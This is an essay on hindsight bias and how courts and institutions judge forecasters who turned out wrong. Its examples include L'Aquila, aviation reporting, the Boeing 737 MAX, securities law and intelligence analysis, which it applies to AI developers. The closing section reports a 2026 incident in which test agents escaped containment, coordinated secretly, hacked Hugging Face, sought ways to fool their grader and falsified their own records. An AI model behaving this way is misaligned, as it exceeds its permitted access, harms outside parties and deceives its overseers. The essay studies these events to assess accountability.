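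In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. One group of participants imagined a hearing before any flood and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding near a drawbridge. Another group imagined a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. Both groups had the same background evidence and were told that the city should take the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the first group would have required the precaution, but 57% of the second found the city negligent.

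An effect of that size could easily change the outcome of the invented case above. The delay there is worth its cost only if it reduces the chance of harm by more than 0.8 percentage points. A juror who would have estimated the reduction at 0.5 points before the disaster might estimate it at 1 point afterwards, and so find a careful developer negligent.

Later research supports these findings, though the average effect is smaller than in the flood experiment. A 2004 review by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest but consistent effect, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations. Large online replications have since reproduced both Fischhoff's result and Baron and Hershey's. Experts show the bias too. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary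 or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. An AI expert who reviews a developer's tests after a catastrophe may well make the same mistake.

### Reducing the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome seems to do very little. Kamin and Rachlinski had a third group, whom the judge warned about hindsight and urged to think of other ways events could have gone, and 56% of them still found the city negligent. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), which Rane quotes, the US Supreme Court said that judges should assess a police officer's use of force without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The principle is correct, but Kamin and Rachlinski's result casts doubt on how much courts achieve by reciting it.

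Having people write down reasons for each possible outcome can reduce hindsight bias. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists who already knew the correct diagnosis how likely they would have been to reach it. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right showed less hindsight bias. A court could similarly ask expert witnesses to list the evidence available before release that the model was safe before they say whether the developer should have seen the danger.

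American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant added a precaution after the accident. If courts treated improvements as admissions, companies would have a reason not to make them. A developer that writes a new test after a failure therefore hasn't conceded that it should have had the test before, although the plaintiff can use other evidence to show that such a test was feasible.

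The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from whoever judges the forecast. A court could appoint reviewers and give them the developer's files as they stood on the release date, mixed with files for models that caused no harm. Without knowing which model had caused harm, the reviewers would judge which developers had tested properly. If they rated the harmful model's file as highly as the others, that would be strong evidence that the harm was bad luck.

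Blind review would be difficult after a famous incident, since any competent reviewer would recognise the model. An AI system with no internet access, whose training data ended before the failure, might partly substitute for a blind reviewer because it could read the same files without knowing what happened next. Its judgment would depend on how well it understood AI testing, so a court should treat it as one more opinion and compare it with those of human experts.

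## How other fields treat forecasters who were wrong

Courts have hardly begun to judge AI developers' forecasts, but other professions have dealt with failed predictions for decades. Seismologists, aircraft makers, company executives and intelligence analysts make forecasts that others rely on. Each field has its own rules about which errors to forgive, and some of those rules have changed forecasters' behaviour in unwanted ways.

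### Earthquakes: the L'Aquila trial

From December 2008, small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a central Italian city of about 72,000 people that an earthquake had razed in 1703. Crispi's legal analysis of the case, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), counts about fifty shocks in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas. His predictions frightened many people, though seismologists consider the method unreliable.

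On 31 March 2009, the day after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake, Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting in L'Aquila of experts from the Major Risks Commission, its scientific advisory body. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013), the meeting lasted about an hour. The experts told local officials that nobody could predict whether a strong earthquake was coming, that a repeat of the 1703 disaster was unlikely, and that swarms of small shocks don't necessarily lead to a large one. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had said in a phone call that the meeting was "more of a media operation" to reassure the public.

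His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview before the meeting that the swarm posed no danger. He called the shocks a good sign because they were discharging energy, an idea most scientists reject. Prompted by a journalist, he encouraged people to stop worrying and have a glass of wine.

Families in L'Aquila traditionally left their houses after a strong shock in case a worse one followed. One shock came late on 5 April and another just after midnight, but many people stayed indoors. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead said the talk of discharging energy had persuaded them they were safe.

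Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, accusing them of assessing the risk badly and giving false reassurance. Many scientists abroad thought Italy was putting seismologists on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, and a former president of the Royal Society compared the case to the persecution of Galileo. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out that the prosecution had never accused the defendants of failing to predict the earthquake.

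In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi called the experts' analysis "superficial, approximate and generic" and sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison. He relied on the commission's duties under Italian law. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that the law used "prediction" in a broad sense that included analysing the causes of disasters and identifying the risks. Experts could therefore fail in their duty to predict even though nobody expected them to give the date of an earthquake.

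An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the judges thought the law was too vague to support a conviction, and thought Billi should have compared the experts' advice with the science of the time. They found nothing wrong with the advice by that standard, because they believed it was only after the disaster that scientists began to take seriously the idea that small earthquakes can trigger larger ones.

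The court chose a sensible test, but it may have got the science wrong. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist who sat on the commission when the reasons came out, told Cartlidge it was "scientifically false" that a swarm of shocks doesn't change the probability of a big one, even though 99 swarms in 100 aren't followed by one. Times Higher Education cites a calculation that the short-term chance of a strong earthquake had risen to about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the usual level. Judges in an AI case would have the same trouble deciding what competent experts knew at the time.

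A 0.1% probability wouldn't have justified emptying the city. Multiplied by the 309 deaths that occurred, it gives an expected loss of about 0.3 lives, and moving 72,000 people for the length of a swarm would have been enormously expensive. But leaving the families' habit alone would have imposed no burden, so under the Hand formula even a tiny risk was reason enough not to tell people they were safe.

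De Bernardinis had told them that, so the appeal court treated him differently. According to Crispi, the court found that he had given a scientific opinion without being an expert or waiting to hear from the experts, and had reassured people without grounds. At the press conference after the meeting, he didn't correct himself and added that no stronger shock was expected. One of the six experts also gave interviews, but he said only that earthquakes can't be predicted, and no witness mentioned relying on him. The court convicted De Bernardinis on 13 counts, acquitted him on the other 16 and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

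In November 2015, Italy's Court of Cassation upheld the acquittals and the only remaining conviction, which was based on what one official had told the public.

Romolo Como, the prosecutor in the appeal, thought the experts were treated too leniently. Cartlidge (2015), in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*, quotes his complaint that when the energy theory came up at the meeting, none of them explained that it was nonsense. Another prosecutor, Giuseppina Fodaroni, answered that the experts' own message was neutral and should have made De Bernardinis more careful. The courts agreed with her, but Como's complaint was reasonable. AI testers who hear an executive exaggerate their results are in much the same position as the experts. If courts won't punish testers for keeping quiet, companies should assign someone to object.

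Crispi thinks even the conviction of De Bernardinis went too far. He argues that manslaughter required the deaths themselves to be foreseeable, but the court mainly showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen people feeling reassured. To show that the earthquake was foreseeable, the court relied on the fact that nobody could rule one out, but Crispi objects that this doesn't make it foreseeable.

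His objection matters for AI because developers often announce that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. If those words alone made any later harm foreseeable, companies would stop using them. The objection is less convincing in De Bernardinis's own case, because he dismissed the danger that residents were worried about, and people stopped taking a precaution as a result.

The courts also had to decide whether his words had caused the deaths. For each victim, they asked whether the person had heard the message, whether it had been decisive, and whether the person would otherwise have stayed outside until 3:32. Judges can answer such questions differently. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that a court in a later civil case refused compensation over the deaths of seven students and blamed the students' own decisions.

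### What the trial did to Italian forecasts

Claims Journal's *Italy Disaster Experts Quit Over Quake Trial* (2012) reports that disaster experts resigned in protest at the 2012 verdict. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, a mayor evacuated a town centre. The alarm spread to neighbouring towns, where officials advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, but nothing happened. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes the new head of civil protection calling such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that if the risk was somewhere between zero and 40%, scientists would now give the figure as 40%.

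One night in Tuscany is weak evidence, and the trial may not fully explain the panic. The president of Italy's geophysics institute thought officials had also communicated badly with one another, and the panic grew from a single tweet by a local council. Still, the spokeswoman was right about the incentive. Forecasters will raise their estimates if they can go to prison for reassuring people but not for alarming them.

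Italy has since found a better response, which is to publish probabilities and test them. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) compares five of the models associated with the country's operational forecasting system and proposes better ways to score them. Small earthquakes happen constantly, so seismologists can find out which model is best without waiting for a disaster.

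Italy also had not decided how much seismic risk to accept. In *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019) argue that this is a political decision that politicians had avoided. Dolce was one of the acquitted experts, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is a good one. Without an agreed level, nobody could say whether a 0.1% chance called for action. Frontier AI developers do have thresholds, but they set these themselves, and the people who would bear the risk have no say.

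The comparison with AI is weakest on control. The seismologists didn't create the fault under L'Aquila and couldn't stop it from moving, so they could only get their advice wrong. A frontier developer builds the hazard, profits from releasing it and can choose to wait, so it deserves less leniency than an adviser. The L'Aquila victims also died because they believed what an official told them. A rule that punished only false reassurance wouldn't help cyberattack victims who had never relied on a developer's statements.

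### Aviation: confidential reports and just culture

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and thought it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

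The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

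Similarly, under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of a crash, and federal law forbids anyone suing for damages to use the board's report as evidence. But courts generally admit its investigators' factual findings, so victims can still use the flight data but must prove fault themselves. Manufacturers and airlines may send engineers, but not lawyers, to help with an investigation.

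In aviation, "just culture" means forgiving honest errors while still punishing recklessness. A 2014 EU regulation protects front-line staff whose decisions were in keeping with their training and experience, but it doesn't protect gross negligence or wilful violations. In doubtful cases, investigators can apply a "substitution test", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. They ask whether another person with the same qualifications and information would probably have done the same thing. The test resembles comparing a developer's forecast with those of competent outsiders, and both are unreliable when a whole industry skips the same check.

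Staff seem much less willing to report incidents when they fear punishment. In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but promised confidentiality and, in most cases, no penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Part of the increase must have come from the new obligation, but controllers would have had good reason to evade it if they could lose their jobs over a report.

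The Netherlands had the reverse experience. In 1998 a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off at Schiphol airport because a truck was towing a jumbo jet across the runway. The controllers had misjudged where the jumbo jet was. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three controllers. In 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes that controllers filed half as many incident reports after the prosecution.

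### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's work on the 737 MAX is an example of conduct that just culture doesn't excuse. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which crashed and killed 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

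Boeing had forecast that pilots would cope with a false activation. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that they would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the nose but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure set off several alarms at once. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic.

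If the four-second assumption had been the only issue, Boeing could have argued that it had followed standard practice and been unlucky. The dispute would then have been about carelessness, and Boeing's argument would probably have failed, because its own test had contradicted the assumption and it could have repeated the test with the alarms sounding.

The case became about dishonesty because of what Boeing told the FAA. In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, learned that MCAS now operated at much lower speeds than he had told the regulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". An unknowing false statement is a mistake, and he could have corrected it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had instead deceived the FAA about the change. The FAA left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the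 pilots' manuals didn't explain it.

Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Forkner went on trial in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat, and the jury acquitted him. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the request of the government, which had reached a new settlement with the company. Prosecutors had written messages and a corporate admission, but they failed to convict any individual of lying. Proving that an AI company lied about a forecast would probably be similarly difficult.

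After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years. Spread evenly, that is one every three years, or about a 10% chance of a crash in any four months. The FAA left the plane in service while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came a little over four months after the first. The decision to accept that risk is much harder to defend than the forecast itself, which may well have been sound.

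Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's software rules as a model for AI. These rules require companies to document their software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of such audits. Its flight-control software, MCAS, did roughly what its specification required, but the specification relied on a fatally mistaken assumption about how pilots would react. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS and ordered a review of the assumptions about pilots' reactions.

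AI companies couldn't copy aviation's methods wholesale. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, using aircraft designs that stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one near miss can prevent many crashes. Frontier developers may replace a model before anyone finishes investigating it. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a motive for caution that software testers don't have.

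The protection for honest reports also belongs to individuals, and it should stay that way. A tester who admits to skipping a check could reasonably get the same immunity as a pilot, but extending it to the tester's employer would excuse the people who set the deadline.

### Company forecasts and the 1995 safe harbour

Until the 1970s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally kept companies from putting forecasts in their official filings because it thought investors would trust them too much. In 1979 it adopted Rule 175, which protects a company's forecast if the company made it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Companies still complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. In 1995 Congress gave them a much broader safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act.

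A company can qualify for protection in two main ways. It can label a statement as a forecast and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results different. Even without those warnings, it is protected unless the shareholder proves that the company actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The law therefore protects careless forecasts, which makes it far more generous than ordinary negligence law.

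Because a company needs only one of the routes, many courts have concluded that good warnings protect even a forecast the company knew was false. *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* (2012), a law review comment, argues for reading the warning route narrowly so that investors keep some protection. That seems right, since it is odd for a company to escape liability for a lie by warning that things might turn out differently.

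*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows how the routes work together. In May 2001, American Express said it expected losses on its high-yield bonds to be substantially lower for the rest of the year. In July, it announced an $826 million charge. The company failed on the warning route because an appeals court thought its warnings were too vague and close to boilerplate, but it still won on the honesty route because the shareholders hadn't shown that it knew the forecast was false.

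Courts disagree about how specific a warning has to be. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a drug company won even though it hadn't mentioned the factor that caused most of its loss, because it had warned of risks of similar importance. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), another court let shareholders sue a medical products company whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. Rosen and Carey, two defence lawyers who reviewed twenty years of decisions, concede that the law isn't completely settled.

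The safe harbour encouraged companies to make forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and drug companies and found that more of them issued forecasts in the year after the law passed. But companies' warnings can be poor. A lawyer writing on the Securities Law Blog describes new clients who had pasted the same disclaimer into every document for years, and thinks it would fail if anyone tested it in court. That is one lawyer's experience, but there is also systematic evidence.

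Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared companies' risk warnings before and after 2005, when the SEC made them compulsory. When the warnings were voluntary, the companies most likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more clearly than other companies. These differences shrank after 2005. If a law required every AI developer to warn about its models, developers might likewise publish a paragraph that their lawyers wrote once and never changed. Requiring a number for each new model would make it harder to reuse the same warning.

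### Forecasts by developers going public

Under the U.S. Code, the safe harbour doesn't cover forecasts connected with takeover bids or an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, or forecasts in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. The IPO exclusion makes sense because investors know least about a company when it first sells shares, but it also leads companies to withhold forecasts. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies going public don't share their projections. Some companies instead went public by merging with a listed shell company, and published optimistic forecasts as they did so. The SEC made the safe harbour unavailable for these mergers in 2024.

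The exception matters for AI because both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for share sales in the summer of 2026. A developer that has filed for an IPO can't use the safe harbour for a forecast in its prospectus about what its next model will do. It has to rely on narrower protections such as Rule 175, which is still in force according to FindLaw's *The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is already public and could use the safe harbour for a similar forecast. Developers that complete an IPO can use the safe harbour for later statements.

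Many statements about dangerous abilities wouldn't qualify for the safe harbour, which covers projections of revenue, management's plans, expected economic performance and the assumptions behind them. "Our next model will double our sales" is clearly a revenue projection, but "Our model cannot help a novice build a weapon" describes a model that already exists, so a court might well treat it as a statement of opinion about the present.

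The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. After the federal government sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, investors argued that this opinion had been false.

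An opinion can still mislead by leaving out its basis. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had looked into the question properly. The statement would also mislead them if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite. A company doesn't have to reveal every fact that points the other way, since investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence.

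This applies well to threshold findings. Investors who hear a developer say "we believe that the model does not reach our threshold" will assume it ran serious tests. If it tested only a version that refuses dangerous questions, or if its biosecurity team had concluded that the model did reach the threshold, the statement could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. Disagreement from one tester among twenty probably wouldn't make the statement misleading.

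The comparison is limited because securities law compensates investors, who chose to take a risk in the hope of profit and could read the warnings first. Someone injured by a toxin made with a model's help had no such choice, and warnings in a prospectus shouldn't defeat that person's claim. SB 53's good-faith exception is closer to Rule 175 than to the 1995 law, because a developer must have been reasonable as well as honest. Any legislature that extends this protection to other laws should keep both conditions and not let developers avoid liability by issuing warnings.

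### Intelligence analysis and accountability ping-pong

American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. A year later they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Critics said the agencies had missed connections in the evidence before the attacks, then seen connections that weren't there in the evidence on Iraq. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After a missed threat, the agencies require less evidence to raise an alarm. That produces false alarms, and criticism of those leads the agencies to require more evidence again.

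None of this makes the analysts any better at telling real threats from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to explain the problem, because it separates skill from willingness to raise an alarm. As an invented example from AI, suppose that the test scores of harmless and dangerous models follow two overlapping bell curves, with the dangerous curve centred d standard deviations higher. A developer raises the alarm whenever a score is more than t standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. It then catches a share Φ(d − t) of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a share Φ(−t) of the harmless ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

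| Tests and attitude | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests (d = 1.5), slow to raise the alarm (t = 1.5) | 50% | 7% |
| Ordinary tests (d = 1.5), quick to raise the alarm (t = 0.25) | 89% | 40% |
| Better tests (d = 2.5), slow to raise the alarm (t = 1.5) | 84% | 7% |
| Better tests (d = 2.5), quick to raise the alarm (t = 1.25) | 89% | 11% |

Punishing a developer for missing a danger makes it flag more models as dangerous, including more harmless ones. Italian seismologists seem to have become quicker to issue warnings in the same way after the L'Aquila earthquake. Only better tests can catch more dangerous models without flagging more harmless ones. However good the tests are, some dangerous and harmless models will still get similar results, which leaves some irreducible uncertainty.

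In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments. The political scientist Robert Jervis agreed that the analysis was poor, but he argued that better work would mostly have made the agencies less certain, because Saddam Hussein's behavior still made it reasonable to suspect that he had weapons. A bad process may therefore not fully explain a wrong forecast, and an investigation of an AI company should check whether it does.

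Forecasters who expect unfair blame protect themselves by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical intelligence estimate in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but might also change policy sharply in either direction. The agency could claim to have predicted any outcome. Officials objected that numbers would suggest too much precision. Tetlock and Mellers reply that readers can't tell whether "quite possible" means a 10% or a 70% chance, and that an agency that means a wide range should state it. A US intelligence directive revised in 2015 moved toward their position by defining "likely", for example, as 55% to 80%. AI developers have no comparable standard for what "cannot rule out" means.

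### Judging analysts by process or by outcome

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that intelligence agencies often judge analysts more on following procedures than on accuracy, on the assumption that good procedures lead to accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers found that nobody had tested this assumption. The agencies already had supervisors' ratings of how well analysts followed the procedures, and could have checked whether the highly rated analysts forecast better. There was also no evidence that the analytical techniques they taught every trainee worked. The same criticism applies to AI safety frameworks, since nobody has shown that developers who follow them more closely make better forecasts.

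Early experiments favoured judging people by process. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose which of two beers a company should promote, told them their choice had done badly, and asked them to divide more marketing money between the two. Students who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results. People who answer for results may keep backing a bad decision in the hope of rescuing it. A developer that has publicly called its model safe could be tempted to do the same.

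In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves judgment only under some conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they have already said. This is a strong argument for telling developers, before they make a forecast, how a regulator will review it.

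Later evidence gave more support to holding forecasters accountable for outcomes. In an experiment published in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared knowledge that was more useful to others. The group that answered for both made better forecasts than the reasoning group and shared more useful knowledge than the accuracy group.

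These results are consistent with the case against judging a developer by one disaster. In the tournament, "outcome" meant a score averaged over many questions, so luck mostly cancelled out and forecasters could learn from the feedback. The beer experiment was closer to a single high-profile failure. Regulators could therefore score developers on their many forecasts of test results, and examine their forecasting process when a rare disaster happens.

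Intelligence analysis differs from AI development in two ways. Analysts study adversaries who hide things from them, while a developer can run its own model as often as it likes, so it should find forecasting easier. Analysts also leave decisions to politicians. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to supply only the probabilities and let elected leaders decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. A frontier developer makes both the forecast and the decision. When it announces that a model is safe enough to release, outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the danger is unlikely or is willing to take the chance, unless it publishes the probability separately from the decision.

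### Where the four fields agree and conflict

None of the four fields has a defensible rule that punishes people just for being wrong. Italy's courts cleared the experts whose advice matched their view of the science, aviation protects honest mistakes, and the Supreme Court protects sincere opinions. Intelligence agencies do often get blamed just for being wrong, and have responded by making their forecasts hard to check. The fields also treat reassuring people without a proper basis, or hiding what one knows, as much worse than being wrong. De Bernardinis and Boeing got into trouble for this, as would a company that failed the *Omnicare* test.

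Aviation gets candid reports by keeping names confidential, while securities law depends on companies publishing what they know. Both approaches could work for AI if employees reported mistakes confidentially to an independent body and the company published its forecasts and answered for them.

It is harder to decide how to treat warnings. The 1995 safe harbour protects companies that warn investors, and the usual result is a disclaimer few people read. In Tuscany, officials who feared prosecution issued warnings that led thousands of people to spend a winter night away from home, and no earthquake came. A developer that knows both cases has reason to warn about everything, which protects the company but tells the public very little. To discourage this, a regulator would have to count false alarms against developers as well as missed dangers, though not necessarily at the same weight. How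 many false alarms to accept to avoid failing to warn about one real weapon capability is a political question, and Italy's politicians avoided a similar one before the L'Aquila earthquake.

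## Investigating a failure: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the work. Many copies of each model ran as agents, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure everything they could do. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and OpenAI thinks they did it to get a better result on the test.

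Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's agents also got into part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Few failures at a frontier developer are as well documented, so this is a good case for asking what the developer should have expected and what it did about the warnings it had.

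### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives most of the dates.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were exchanging messages | The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
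| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocked out a shared internal service | Responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, tightened restrictions and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and then broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the attack | OpenAI's investigators | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

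The on-call staff knew about the agents' messages on 27 June, and the internal team had seen some of them a month earlier. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know in early July that the agents had a message board.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. Hacking tests produce suspicious activity by design, so a responder who traces an alarm to one may think the test explains it. Whether that was careless depends partly on whether anyone had told the staff what an agent in a hacking test should never do. If OpenAI had no rule about this, the managers who should have written one are more to blame than the staff.

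The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it found, and the agents later got out through a different one that nobody knew about. But before restarting, OpenAI had seen agents evade their restrictions in May and again in June, and its two days of repairs didn't address why they kept trying. Waiting another week would have delayed some test results. OpenAI may have had good reasons to restart that it hasn't published. If it had written down on 7 July how likely it thought another escape was, an investigator could now tell whether it misjudged the risk or never considered it.

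OpenAI wrote in August that hindsight had revealed early signs which "could have triggered an earlier response". It was conceding that an earlier response was possible, but not that a reasonable company would have made one. A fairer test than hindsight would be to show experienced responders from other companies the 27 June alarm, without names or dates, among fifty ordinary alarms from hacking tests. OpenAI's decision would look careless if most of them picked it out as a reason to stop, but if they couldn't tell it from the others, the signal is clear only in hindsight.

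### Whether the models' ability was a surprise

The incident may have happened because OpenAI misjudged what its models could do, what they were likely to do, or how well the test environment would contain them.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the details of the incident would have been hard to predict but that the ability to carry it out should have surprised nobody. The AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which the institute estimated would take human experts several days. The security firm Irregular had seen the same model discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software while attempting a test. Three other benchmarks provided similar evidence.

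Epoch wrote after the event, when it is easy to pick out the results that turned out to matter. Some of those results were also very recent, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only that month. But OpenAI didn't need the benchmarks, because it had better evidence of what agents could do. By 5 July, its own responders had found that agents had taken control of a service inside the company.

OpenAI ran the test because it thought the models might be excellent hackers, so it may not have misjudged their capability. Its mistake seems to have been not applying this forecast to its own test environment. A developer testing whether a model can break into well-defended systems has to contain the model as though it can.

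### Whether anyone could have predicted the conduct

Epoch considered the models' choice to attack separately from their ability to do so, and the choice was more surprising. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the incident, later listed her mistaken assumptions from before she started. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. She had also thought they wanted to steal the test answers, but they had already worked out how to produce those, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the program that would grade them.

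Cotra was also struck that some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information that would help the group, and that others pressed them to do it. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of what they had done, and she had not previously seen AI agents try to cover up their behaviour in such a sophisticated way.

Her surprise is good evidence of what outsiders expected, because she studies this sort of behaviour professionally. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected, because she relied on the company's public statements, while some of its staff had seen agents leaving messages in May.

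There had also been public warnings that agents might do something like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR published a review of 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI had supplied information for the review. Epoch mentions a case in which the AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model attacked the system running the test.

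Impossible tasks came up repeatedly. The OpenAI agent that first tried to get around its restrictions, on 8 May, had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. In July, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones whose test questions had no solution. Nobody had intended those questions to be unsolvable. OpenAI probably couldn't have removed them all, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a particular vulnerability is exploitable, but it could have paid special attention to agents that kept trying without making progress.

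OpenAI could also have tested for the tendency directly. After the incident, it set up decoy targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them so often that a handful of runs would have revealed the behaviour. Given METR's 44 incidents and what OpenAI's own staff saw in May, a careful developer would probably have built such a test before July.

Even a much rarer tendency would have been dangerous at this scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single one set up the main message board that the others joined. If only one agent in 10,000 were inclined to do that, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would is

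1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

OpenAI has a much better excuse for failing to predict that 700 agents would then organise themselves into teams, or that evidence would be falsified.

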